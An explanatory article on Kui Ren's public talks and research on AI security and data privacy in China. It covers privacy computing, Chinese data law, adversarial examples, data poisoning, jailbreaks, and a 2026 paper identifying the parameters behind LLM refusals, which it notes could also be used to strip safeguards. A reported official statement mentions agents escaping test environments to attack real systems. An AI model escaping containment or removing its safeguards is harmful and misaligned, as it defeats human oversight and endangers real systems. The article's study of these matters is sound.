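# Kui Ren's public talks on AI security and trustworthy AI in China

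## Who Kui Ren is and where he has spoken

Kui Ren (任奎, Ren Kui in Chinese order) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on data security, privacy and the security of AI systems. He began his academic career in the United States and returned in 2018 to Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, where he headed the colleges of computer science and cyberspace security. Since July 2026 he has run the administration of Hangzhou Dianzi University, a public university in the same city. He also sits on national committees that advise on data policy and set data standards.

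AI security here means protecting AI systems, their data and their users from attack, leakage and misuse. Some of the problems, such as stolen databases, are old. Machine learning brought new ones, because an attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from or change an image slightly so that the model misreads it. Large models (the usual Chinese term for language or multimodal models trained on broad data) have created more problems, and so have agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through software tools with limited human direction. In China the subject is also political, because the state has a standing formula for how growth and security should go together.

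### Career

Ren earned his bachelor's degree at Zhejiang University in 1998 and his doctorate at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts in 2007, according to 新浪科技's *计算机专家任奎任杭州电子科技大学副校长* (2026), a notice on the Chinese portal Sina's technology pages. He then taught at the Illinois Institute of Technology and at the State University of New York at Buffalo, where he gained tenure and a named chair.

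Ren has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering and is known mainly for his work on data and device security. According to 杭州高新区(滨江)区块链与数据安全研究院 (2024), a Hangzhou research institute that he helps oversee, the American Association for the Advancement of Science cited his work on cloud data security and on the security of wireless and intelligent systems when it elected him a fellow. So he seems to have come to AI as a security engineer, concerned first with who might attack a system and how. Research on whether an advanced AI might come to pursue its own goals is largely separate.

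Zhejiang University made Ren a chair professor in 2018. In 2019 it opened a college of cyberspace security with him as dean, according to *网络空间安全研究中心团队情况介绍表*, a staff profile from 浙江大学网络空间安全研究中心. By April 2024 he was dean of computer science as well. He also became executive deputy director of the State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security, a research centre that the central government designates as a national priority. The laboratory's director is Chen Chun, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

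His outside posts matter for weighing what he says. Sina's notice lists him as a member of the national expert advisory committee on data, the national technical committee for data standards and Zhejiang province's political consultative conference. The head of the National Data Administration chairs the standards committee. A later edition of the profile from Zhejiang University's cyberspace security research center lists Huawei, Alibaba, Ant Group and Amazon among his research funders, along with Chinese and American public agencies. According to the same profile, the college hosts a research base of the education ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

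This gives Ren an interest in what he recommends, though it doesn't make him a government spokesman. The Hangzhou institute announced in 2024 that he would lead a city-backed project to build tools for testing the security of large models. If he calls for more testing, he may be right, but he is also partly calling for work that his own groups do.

In July 2026 Ren became a vice president of Hangzhou Dianzi University, in charge of its day-to-day administration, according to a Sina report of 15 July. The university's president, Chen Jiming, had just left to lead another university in the province. On 29 July Zhejiang University removed Ren as dean of both colleges and named Yin Jianwei dean of computer science, according to 科学网's *尹建伟任浙江大学计算机学院院长* (2026), which reprinted the college's account. Ren said he would stay on as a professor and a leader of the discipline.

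### Recorded talks

Ren's talks are sparsely documented. The fullest records are two abstracts from IEEE ICCC, a communications engineering conference held yearly in China: *security and privacy in intelligent voice systems* (2023) and *Data Security* (2024). Huawei Cloud's *Unleashing AI Productivity with Security* is a conference agenda that lists his slot and talk title. Black Hat, a commercial security conference in the United States, published his biography on a 2024 speaker page without naming a talk. News items from Zhejiang University's State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security (浙江大学区块链与数据安全全国重点实验室) record forums that he convened or co-chaired.

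| Date | Venue | Title | Subject, or Ren's part | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | IEEE ICCC | Security and privacy in intelligent voice systems | Attacks on voice systems, and ways to keep speech private | Abstract |
| 26 April 2024 | Forum on blockchain and data security, China Electronic Information Annual Conference, Ningbo | None given | Convened the forum | News summary from 浙江大学区块链与数据安全全国重点实验室 |
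| 2024 | IEEE ICCC | Data Security: Challenges and Progresses | Data security and privacy techniques | Abstract |
| 2024 | Black Hat USA | None given | Listed as a speaker | Biography only |
| 11 August 2024 | Forum on trusted data spaces, CCF BigData conference, Qingdao | None given | Co-chaired the forum | News summary from 浙江大学区块链与数据安全全国重点实验室 |
| 5 June, no year given | Huawei Cloud session on AI and security | Network Defense Based on AI Agents | AI agents in network defence | Agenda entry |
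| 29 July 2026 | Staff meeting, College of Computer Science and Technology, Zhejiang University | None | Remarks on leaving the deanship | Press summary in 科学网 |

Only the two abstracts come close to Ren's own wording, and even they use "we" and describe what a talk would cover. The 2026 remarks are the most recent item and the least useful on AI. According to the college's paraphrase, he said what a departing dean usually says at such a meeting. He backed the university's decision, thanked his colleagues and listed the college's progress, including its greater capacity to serve major national needs.

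The session on the Huawei agenda probably took place in June 2024, 2025 or 2026. The agenda lists Ren as dean of computer science at Zhejiang, a post he gave up in July 2026, while his 2023 conference biography still lists him as associate dean.

Who runs a venue affects what a speaker is likely to say there. IEEE is a professional society of engineers, and a talk at its conference addresses other researchers, who will want methods and results. The China Computer Federation (CCF), which organised the Qingdao conference, is also a professional society. The Huawei session was a vendor's event, and Huawei was one of Ren's funders. Ren had the first five minutes, enough for a welcome and a thesis but not much argument. The president of Huawei's cloud security business spoke for the next twenty, and the programme closed with the launch of a white paper on AI security.

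The table omits China's three best-known public venues for talks on AI security because no speech by Ren at any of them has been found. They still matter because Chinese experts usually discuss the subject in front of the press there.

The World Internet Conference meets at Wuzhen, in Ren's home province. China Daily describes it as an international organisation founded in Beijing in July 2022 by a group that includes two state internet bodies, Alibaba, Tencent and GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators. Officials use it to announce policy. Li (2025) reports in *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* that at the 2025 meeting the Cyberspace Administration's chief engineer, Wu Dong, said China would keep prioritising AI development in its plan for 2026 to 2030.

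China Cybersecurity Week is a public information campaign. Ten party and state bodies run it, including the Communist Party's propaganda department, the Cyberspace Administration and the police ministry, according to Xinhua reporters 王 and 萧 (2026) in *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕*. A speaker there is in effect a guest of the regulator, so open criticism of its rules would be surprising.

The provincial cyberspace office and police guide the West Lake cybersecurity conference (西湖论剑) in Hangzhou, and the security company DBAPPSecurity helps run it, according to 张 (2026), in *在数贸看未来 西湖论剑探寻AI时代安全跃迁新路径*. The company's chairman, Fan Yuan, also chairs the conference, and he used his 2026 speech to promote the firm's new "digital employee" for security work. Ren would be an obvious guest, given his field and his city. He does not appear in the 2026 report, which quotes three speakers, or in the *People's Daily*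 account of the 2025 conference by 谷 (2025), *系好数据“安全带”*, which quotes four. With so few speakers quoted, this is weak evidence that he did not attend.

### The word *anquan*

Chinese has one common word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so a translator into English has to choose between them. Safety usually means freedom from accidental harm, and security means protection from someone who intends harm.

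*具身智能安全* (陆, 黄 and colleagues, 2025), a report of a China Computer Federation workshop on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, shows how broad the meaning of *anquan* can be. One participant, Yang Yaodong of Peking University, divided the *anquan* of the models that control such machines into internal and external kinds. Internal *anquan* is a model's ability to follow human values of its own accord. External *anquan* is its ability to withstand deliberate attacks and unfamiliar situations. An English-speaking researcher would call the first AI safety, or alignment, and would call resistance to attack security.

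Ren's Chinese profile gives his field as 人工智能安全, which his English biographies for IEEE and Black Hat translate as "AI security". The same term appears in the Chinese title of China's main guidance document on AI risk, which is called the AI Safety Governance Framework in English. "Security" describes Ren's work better than "safety" because the topics he lists are data protection, privacy and the defence of devices and vehicles.

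Translation can also change the words around *anquan*. Fudan University's Chinese introduction to an article by 姚 (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, describes the Chinese approach as 发展与安全并重, literally "giving equal weight to development and *anquan*". The English headline replaces "development" with "innovation" and "equal weight" with "balancing", which suggests, as the Chinese does not, that more of one means less of the other. Two English reports of the same sentence in a speech can therefore differ in substance. Where the Chinese is available, the surrounding words usually show whether *anquan* means security or safety. Mentions of attackers, leaks and encryption point to security, while mentions of accidents, values and loss of control point to safety.

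### The policy background

The official formula is "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), a survey of Chinese cybersecurity policy in the magazine 中国网信杂志, traces the idea to a 2016 speech in which Xi Jinping called security the precondition for development and development the guarantee of security. He wanted the two to advance together. The party's Central Committee has since made the formula a guiding principle of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030.

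The formula is nearly useless as a guide to any one person's opinion. It contains no rule for cases where the two aims conflict, such as when deciding whether to delay a model that has failed a test. A regulator who wants slower releases and a company that wants faster ones can both endorse it. If a Chinese academic repeats it, the informative part is whatever he adds about which risk he means, which control he wants, and who should bear the cost.

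The Cyberspace Administration turns much of this policy into rules for online data and AI services, and it has been more specific about the risks. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, named five kinds of AI risk, which 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) sets out in full:

- Weaknesses built into the technology. Models reason in ways that people cannot inspect, a tiny change to an input can produce a wrong answer, and training data can carry bias.
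- Jumps in capability. Some frontier models find software flaws so well that defences built on patching known holes no longer suffice. Wang also pointed to agents that had escaped test environments and attacked real systems, and warned of an extreme loss of control.
- The spread of agents. AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and an agent with full access to a computer can serve an intruder as a spy or a stepping stone.
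- Misuse and social harm, including illegal content, easier entry into risky biological research, and falling demand for some kinds of labour.
- "Technological hegemony", meaning export controls, allegedly false test reports about other countries' models, and the spread of foreign values through training data.

The list again shows how broadly *anquan* is used. A computer scientist could test the first item in a laboratory, while the last is a complaint about other governments, presumably mainly the United States. Ren has published mostly on the first and third items.

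Wang's worry about loss of control came six weeks after a speech by Xi. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi asked how humans should get along with machines that begin to think, and how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. In expert comments on the speech collected in DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies treats firm human control as the party's precondition for everything else it wants from AI. She notes that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI.

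Experts disagree about how significant this is. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real change in posture, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches. She adds that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' concern about AI systems whose aims differ from their makers' aims. She points out that the word "controllable" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

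In July 2024 Ren chaired a meeting at the Hangzhou institute at which Chen Chun, the laboratory's director, used the term in that last sense, calling for data security technology that is "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控). Chen was talking about China's dependence on foreign suppliers, not about an AI system escaping its operators.

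## Data security and the use of data for AI

Ren's fullest statement on data is the abstract of "Data Security: Challenges and Progresses", his 2024 talk at IEEE ICCC. He writes that AI and large language models have made the ability to develop and use data a measure of how competitive companies and countries are. He lists the threats as "information leakage, data damage, or privacy breaches". The remedies he gives are differential privacy, multi-party computation, privacy-preserving machine learning and the security of large language models.

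Someone who sees data mainly as a competitive asset will want to use it without exposing it, and three of Ren's four remedies address how to do that. He doesn't mention laws, regulators or consent, but the abstract is a single paragraph written for engineers, so the omission is weak evidence of his wider views.

### Advice to the data agency

On 12 June 2024 Ren lectured on the theory and practice of "privacy computing", the usual Chinese name for such techniques. His audience was the National Data Administration, the agency that promotes the sharing and use of data. More than 110 officials attended, including the agency's whole staff, according to Zhejiang University's *Professor Ren Kui, Executive Deputy Director of the State Key Laboratory* (2024). The other lecturer was Wei Tao, the chief technical security officer of Ant Group, which is one of Ren's research funders.

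The news item summarises both lectures together and quotes neither man. The lectures covered the state of privacy computing in China and abroad, the difficulties of using it in industry, and "lightweight" versions for particular industries. The agency's head, Liu Liehong, made the political argument that privacy computing helps to make data "usable but invisible", so that organisations can share and trade it more safely.

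Ren uses nearly the same slogan in *密码应用:从安全通信到数据可用不可见* (2024), a survey with his Zhejiang colleagues Zhang Bingsheng and Zhang Cong. The survey traces the uses of cryptography from secure messaging, through cloud storage and electronic voting, to computing on data that stays hidden. Older cryptography protected data from outsiders, while privacy computing also protects it from the partner helping to analyse it.

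He has also worked on "trusted data spaces", shared systems where organisations exchange data under common rules and technical controls. The education ministry's centre for graduate education accepted his proposal for a teaching case on how China builds them, according to 浙江大学区块链与数据安全全国重点实验室. In August 2024, the laboratory reported, he visited a data space institute in Hefei to discuss joint research, including ways to test whether data handling complies with the rules. His interest in data governance therefore goes beyond cryptography, although these notices cover only his activities, not his arguments.

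### How the techniques work

**Differential privacy** protects the people behind a published statistic. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease, and an outsider already knows the diagnosis of every patient but one. An exact count would give away the last diagnosis. The hospital therefore adds random noise before publishing. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of results S,

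P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε is, the less any one person's record can affect what the hospital publishes. For a count, the hospital only needs to add random noise from a Laplace distribution (a peak at zero with tails on both sides) of scale 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the average error is two patients, and one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65. That error is small for a count of 120 but makes a count of three nearly useless.

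The protection also weakens with each count published. If the hospital publishes ten such counts about the same patients, the values of ε add up to 5 and the factor rises to about 148. The hospital also still holds the original records, which the noise does not protect if someone steals the database.

In the local version, each person adds noise to their data before handing it over, so nobody has to trust the collector. But with 10,000 people and the same ε, the typical error in the total is a hundred times larger, about 283 instead of 2.8. Qin Zhan, a colleague of Ren's, specialises in the local version, according to Zhejiang University's staff profile.

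**Multi-party computation** lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Additive secret sharing is the simplest form. Say hospital A has 120 patients, hospital B has 75, and a health agency wants the total. Everyone does the arithmetic modulo 1,000, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1,000.

1. A picks a random number, 734, and keeps it. A sends B the difference, 120 − 734 = −614, which is 386 modulo 1,000.
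2. B picks 251 and keeps it. B sends A the difference, 75 − 251 = −176, which is 824.
3. A adds the two numbers it holds, 734 + 824 = 1,558, and sends the agency 558. B adds 386 + 251 and sends 637.
4. The agency adds 558 + 637 = 1,195, which is 195 modulo 1,000. That is the true total.

B learns nothing from the number 386, because any patient count at A could have produced it. If A had 500 patients and had picked 114, B would have received the same number.

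However, if the agency tells the hospitals the total, B can subtract its own 75 from 195 and learn A's count. No cryptography can prevent this, because B needs only the total and its own count. Two hospitals can keep their counts from each other only if the total goes to someone else. With three hospitals, each could learn the total and still find out only the sum of the other two counts. The method also fails if the agency colludes with one hospital, and it cannot detect false counts.

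**Privacy-preserving machine learning** is a family of methods, and Ren does not say in his abstract which he prefers. In the best known, federated learning, a central server sends a model to participants such as hospitals. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and returns only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages these changes and repeats the process. The records never leave the hospital, but the changes can reveal something about them, so engineers often add secret sharing or differential privacy. In 2024, a team at Ren's laboratory won a distinguished paper award at a leading security conference for combining federated learning with differential privacy and setting a separate privacy level for each record.

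Ren's last item, the security of large language models, is a field rather than a technique. It includes problems such as corrupted training data and leakage from finished models. The Hangzhou testing project he leads covers model data, the surrounding software and generated content.

### What protection costs

Adding secret-shared numbers costs almost nothing. Multiplying them is harder, because each party holds only a piece of each number. A standard solution is to give the parties shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c, prepared in advance. To multiply x by y, the parties reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and compute shares of

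xy = c + db + ea + de

Each multiplication uses up one prepared set and requires the parties to exchange messages. A large model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces, so communication becomes the main bottleneck.

Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the messages. The user encrypts the data, a server calculates on the encrypted version, and only the user can decrypt the answer. The drawback is computing time. Jinghua Misuan (荆华密算), a Chinese start-up that sells encrypted computing for chatbots, says that traditional schemes run more than 1,000 times slower than ordinary computation. At that rate, a one-second reply would take about 17 minutes. In 今日热点网's *践行总体国家安全观，荆华密算亮相2026WAIC，以密态计算让AI“好用”更“敢用’* (2026), a promotional article, the company says it has cut the slowdown to a commercially usable level and that one large deployment lost only 0.5% in accuracy. The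 article gives a figure for the older schemes' slowdown but not for the company's own, so it is poor evidence that the problem has been solved.

In *当AI成为“伙伴”，如何守住数据安全底线？* (2026), the company's founder, Lin Xiuchun, told 人民网 that neither hackers nor the vendor can see a user's files. But the company has also arranged insurance that pays users after a leak, which implies that some risk remains.

A company can also promise not to keep customers' data, which avoids the slowdown of encrypted computing. Zhipu AI, a large Chinese model developer, announced a "no data retention" option for business customers in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026). Customers who use it have to trust Zhipu to delete the data it receives.

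Labour is another cost. Liu Liwei, Fu Chaohao and colleagues reviewed privacy techniques for every stage from data collection to use in *数据要素流通全流程隐私关键技术*. They found that researchers mostly study one stage at a time and that the resulting tools are often incompatible, so companies have to pay staff to fit them together. Ren's list of techniques has the same gap, because a hospital using all of them would still need someone to design the whole system.

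### What the law requires

China's Data Security Law treats data security more broadly than Ren's abstract does. Under the law, as quoted in Hong Yanqing's slides *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展* (2023), data is secure when it is effectively protected and lawfully used, and when its holder can keep it that way. A company could guard a database perfectly and still fail this test by using the data unlawfully. The Personal Information Protection Law adds that no organisation or individual may infringe people's rights in their personal information.

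The Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since 1 January 2025, set out more detailed duties under these laws. Article 5 requires data to be protected in grades, according to its importance and the harm that a leak or misuse would cause. The regulations also clarify what counts as "important data" and when data may leave the country, as Clyde & Co's *What You Need to Know about China’s Regulations on the Management* (2024) explains. "Important data" roughly means data whose misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public health. In an expert commentary, Jiang Yan (蒋艳) lists notice and consent, risk assessment and platforms' supervision of other companies among the regulations' main duties.

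| Duty | What a technical control can do | What still needs people or an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Protect data according to its grade | Encrypt it, restrict access, detect tampering | Decide how much harm a leak would do |
| Give notice and obtain consent | Record each permission and block other uses | Explain the use honestly, and offer a real chance to refuse |
| Identify and declare important data | Search databases for likely cases | Confirm the classification and inspect the holder |
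| Assess the risks to important data | Measure leakage, or set a limit on ε | Judge whether the purpose justifies the risk |
| Control transfers abroad | Keep raw records in China and send only results | Decide whether the results may leave |
| Supervise other companies on a platform | Log what each company does with the data | Write contracts and punish breaches |

Ren's techniques are most useful for the first duty and for transfers abroad, though even for transfers the legal position is not obvious. The Personal Information Protection Law exempts anonymised information only if nobody can restore it. The holders of secret shares can restore the original data by combining their shares, so a regulator could reasonably treat the shares as personal information.

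Consent is the hardest duty to automate, though some researchers are trying. Xia Hu, Wu Zhigang and colleagues (2026), in *面向个人数据要素化的可信授权系统设计*, built a prototype in which people grant access to particular fields of their data, and a blockchain records each use and pays them a share of the income. One complete access and payment used about 1.58 million units of "gas", the measure of computing work on some blockchains. This is about 75 times the 21,000 units used by an ordinary Ethereum payment. The researchers consider the cost manageable, which may be true for a valuable medical record but probably not for a single click on a website.

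Article 19 of the regulations applies most directly to AI developers. It requires providers of generative AI to strengthen the security of their training data and deal with the risks. Differential privacy during training would help, but it would not show whether the developer had a right to the data.

### Who may collect the data

Technical protection does not determine who may lawfully collect data or what the state may do with it. Suppose an app records its users' locations without permission, then uses multi-party computation with an insurer to work out which users drive at night. Even if the cryptography worked perfectly and neither company saw the other's records, the users would still pay higher premiums because of data the app should never have had.

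Privacy computing could even make this problem worse, because organisations that once refused to pool their data for fear of losing control of it can now do so more safely. This helps hospitals study a disease, but it also helps an agency combine bank, travel and health records to produce a list of suspects. The people on that list may well face consequences, even though the records stay hidden.

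Chinese law gives the state considerable room to obtain data. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when police and state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crime. These bodies must follow strict approval procedures, but the approval comes from within the state. Encryption might stop an official from taking data secretly, but it does little to protect the data if a company holds the keys and is legally required to hand the data over.

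Ren does not address this objection in his 2024 abstract, and the summary of his lecture to the National Data Administration includes no reply to it. His approach can be partly defended, however, because multi-party computation requires the participants to agree in advance on what they will calculate, and each can refuse to take part. A hospital that agrees to a count of patients does not hand over records that someone could later use for another purpose. This limits misuse, provided that the hospital is free to refuse and its interests match those of its patients.

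Some of Ren's work also protects data before anyone collects it. In his 2023 IEEE ICCC abstract on voice systems, he describes "speech sanitization", which uses faint ultrasound and small changes to the sound to hide a speaker's words and voiceprint from a recording device. It works without the collector's cooperation, so it comes closer than anything else in the two abstracts to giving ordinary people some control over collection, although it protects only speech and only people who have the equipment.

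Demand for data is growing. In June 2026 the Chinese government issued a plan to produce more and better datasets for industrial AI. An April draft, translated in CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction* (2026), describes data as a growing bottleneck. Rules on data rights still lag behind this demand. According to Ji's *China vows stricter AI safeguards as OpenClaw sparks security fears*, Liu Liehong has promised a new data property rights framework as part of stronger AI security. As a government adviser on data, Ren is well placed to say whose rights the framework should protect.

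## Large-model risks, trustworthy AI and the pace of development

Ren has said less in public about large models than about data. In his 2024 abstract for IEEE ICCC, he names large-model security as a topic but doesn't explain what might go wrong. He is more specific about causes in his 2023 abstract on voice systems for the same conference, where he blames the growing threats to these systems on the "endogenous vulnerability of AI" and the "natural openness" of connected devices.

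"Endogenous" means coming from within. A model that learns from examples will handle some inputs badly even if its programmers made no mistakes. In both kinds of attack described in the abstract, an outside attacker exploits such a weakness. One uses magnetic signals to give a voice assistant commands without its owner noticing, and the other alters sound so that the system takes one speaker for another. Ren was writing about voice assistants, so this is only a hint of how he sees large models.

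### Agents and the Huawei session

The only public item that links Ren to AI agents is his five-minute slot on the Huawei Cloud agenda, "Network Defense Based on AI Agents". The agenda is dated 5 June without a year, but Huawei (2026) announced that its cloud conference, INSPIRE 2026, opened in Shanghai on 5 June 2026. The session almost certainly belonged to that conference, since the host, date and theme of agents all match. Ren's is the only name listed beside the title. No abstract, recording or press account of the talk is known, so his attendance is unconfirmed.

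The title presents agents as a means of protecting networks. Later in the same session, the chief technology officer of Yonyou, a Chinese business software company, was due to speak about guardrails for companies' own agents, which treats agents more as a risk. Ren may have covered that risk too. An agent that defends a network needs the power to read logs, block traffic and disconnect machines, and an intruder who took it over would gain those powers.

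Ren had little reason to dwell on this at the conference, because Huawei launched a platform for business agents there. His cyberspace security college also has a joint laboratory with Huawei for system and data security, according to the college's staff profile.

### What "trustworthy" means

At the end of the 2023 abstract, Ren promises to discuss the role of security and privacy in "facilitating the trustworthy and sustainable development of AIoT" (AI combined with internet-connected devices). This is the closest he comes to a public statement on trustworthy AI, and he doesn't define "trustworthy".

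Researchers usually call an AI system trustworthy if someone can show that it has stated properties, such as robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability. Chinese policy writers have used the term more broadly. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which a Chinese state think tank co-wrote in 2021 and CSET translated, recommends federated learning and differential privacy, but also new legislation, commercial insurance for AI and caution in research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work.

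Ren's two abstracts cover robustness and privacy but not fairness or explainability, and he gives no view on artificial general intelligence. The omission of fairness matters because few applicants would call a bank's lending model trustworthy if it rejected them for coming from a particular province, even if it resisted every attack and leaked no data.

### How attacks on models work

Ren's research is much more specific than his talks. In 2020 he reviewed adversarial examples with Zheng, Qin and Liu in the journal *Engineering*. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The field's standard formula for the worst small change, δ*, is

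δ* = argmax L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the input, y is the correct answer, f is the model, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. ε limits the size of the change, and "argmax" means the change that makes L as large as possible.

Small changes to an image can have a large effect when they all push a model's score in the same direction. For example, a model might multiply each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. A total above zero means "stop sign", and this image scores 0.6. A person would hardly notice if every pixel changed by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. If every change lowers the score, they add up to 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, so the score falls to −0.4 and the model no longer classifies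 the image as a stop sign. The worst change has a hundred times the effect of a typical random one of the same size, so a tester who tries only random noise will probably never find it.

The course slides *专题2：人工智能安全*, by a Zhejiang colleague, 冀, illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that reads an altered stop sign as a green light and drives on. They also cover model theft and data poisoning.

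Data poisoning, the corruption of training data, can produce a model that passes ordinary tests and fails only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

A trained model can also leak its training data. A language model may repeat a rare passage it has memorised, such as someone's address, or its answers may reveal whether a particular record was in the training set. The survey *大语言模型安全与隐私风险综述*, by Jiang, Yang and colleagues, traces security threats and privacy leaks through a language model's pre-training, fine-tuning and use. Its authors include Zhejiang researchers but not Ren.

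The 2020 review dates from when most of this work concerned images. With language models, the usual attack is a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Changes to an image must stay within the small limit ε, but a "small" change to a prompt has no clear meaning, so the attacker has far more freedom. Ren co-authored at least two 2025 papers that develop jailbreaks, so his group studies attacks as well as defences, as is normal in security research.

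### A 2026 study of safety inside the model

*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigates which of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) make it refuse harmful requests. Ren is the last of seven authors and Zheng Tianhang is the corresponding author, so the paper is better evidence of the group's work than of Ren's own opinions.

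The researchers first gave a model harmful requests from a public collection. A second model, acting as judge, estimated the probability that each answer was safe, and the average of these estimates is the safety score S. They then calculated how quickly S changes when each parameter θᵢ changes. Words come in whole units that nobody can adjust by a tiny amount, so for this step they replaced each word with a smooth blend of possible words. Finally, they multiplied the result by σ, a standard deviation that stands in for how far further training is likely to move the parameter:

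ESI(θᵢ) = |σ(θᵢ) × ∂S/∂θᵢ|

ESI stands for "expected safety impact". A parameter scores highly if safety is sensitive to it and training is likely to move it.

Qi and colleagues tested the ranking in three ways. They added random noise to the top-ranked parameters to see whether safety collapsed. They took models without safety training and trained only the top-ranked 1% of parameters for 100 steps. They also taught new tasks to models that already had safety training, changing only the 10% of parameters with the lowest scores. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on two public test sets, HarmBench and WildJailbreak, so lower is safer.

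| Experiment | Before | Parameters picked at random | Parameters picked by ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to 1% of parameters | 15.3 / 30.5 | 15.6 / 31.6 | 59.1 / 67.5 |
| Safety training of 1% | 41.2 / 62.5 | 34.8 / 55.6 | 7.4 / 19.1 |
| Training 10% to sort news stories | 15.0 / 30.5 | 25.4 / 46.8 | 15.8 / 32.4 |

The first row is the best evidence that the ranking identifies parameters that affect safety. Adding noise to a random 1% of the parameters did almost nothing, while adding it to the top-ranked 1% nearly quadrupled the rate of successful attacks on HarmBench. Adding noise to parameters chosen by the best rival ranking raised the rate only to 37.6%. In the second experiment, successful attacks fell by about two thirds or more across three models and two sets of safety data.

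The third experiment also went well, though not quite as well as Qi and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that their method keeps the loss of safety "within 1%". Across three models and three tasks, the success rate rose by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points, and by more than 1.5 points in every case on WildJailbreak. That is still far better than random selection, which raised the rate by 8.8 to 17.8 points.

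Preserving a model's safety is of limited use if the model was not very safe to begin with. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, one of the models in the experiment, had already had safety training, yet 58% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it before the experiment and about 60% afterwards. The method also needs access to a model's parameters, and anyone with that access could use the same ranking to remove the model's safeguards.

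### Does security slow development?

To the extent that Ren has a public position, it is that security helps development. In his 2023 abstract he linked security to "sustainable development", and in his 2024 abstract he presented threats to data as a reason for more research. He did not call for delaying any product in either one.

Many Chinese institutions take the same line, which is close to the state formula on development and security. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, argues in *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) that industry can develop sustainably only with a "security core" inside its "development flywheel". 大众新闻's *AI向前，安全必须先行* (2026), a commentary on a forum at China Cybersecurity Week, calls security the precondition of innovation rather than a limit on it. The scientist Gong Ke emphasizes development instead. In an interview with the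 news site Caixin, *对话龚克* (2026), he argues that failing to develop AI is the greatest insecurity, and that nobody should halt progress by demanding absolute safety. He wants flexible regulation and ethical rules that engineers build into their designs.

There is a good case that security helps. A hospital won't give patient records to a model that leaks them, so better protection can create customers. The study by Qi and colleagues also offers some evidence that extra safety need not reduce a model's ability. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3 answered 78.0% of the problems correctly under their method and 77.8% with randomly chosen parameters, up from 71.1% before the training.

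But arguments about pace are mostly about when to release a model, and security can plainly delay a release. The clearest example comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Participants met in London in April 2026, and 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints their statement in full. The participants want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyberattack ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They also want a legal agreement to back this, because they think voluntary promises are not enough.

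The signatories would probably accept that security helps development in the long run, since they warn that a disaster could do to AI what Chernobyl did to nuclear power. But the cost comes sooner and falls on the company that has to delay its model while competitors sell theirs. Security enables development for an industry over ten years, but often not for a single firm over three months. Ren hasn't said publicly what he would do when security holds a firm back.

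Delaying the general release of a powerful model can help defenders a lot. Huawei's global cybersecurity officer, Yang Xiaoning, told the Cybersecurity Week forum that attackers first use a software flaw an average of 1.1 days after it is disclosed, 大众新闻 reported. Few hospitals or water companies can repair their systems that fast. If trusted defenders get the model some weeks before everyone else, they can find and fix flaws first. Agents that defend networks, the subject of Ren's Huawei slot, might also shorten repair times, which would weaken the case for long delays.

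### Can tests show that a model is trustworthy?

Ren leads the Hangzhou testing project, so he presumably thinks testing is useful. He has made no known public statement on how far he would trust a good result.

Anyone can repeat a test and use it to compare models, and a bad result is hard to dispute. Tests can also measure something more general than the attacks they contain. Qi and colleagues computed their ranking from one collection of harmful requests, and it also worked on two others.

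A good result is harder to interpret. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. By a standard statistical rule, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the model receives a million such requests a day, it could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day. The rule also holds only if later requests resemble the ones in the test, and an attacker will look for requests that don't. Similarly, random noise almost never produces the worst change to an image.

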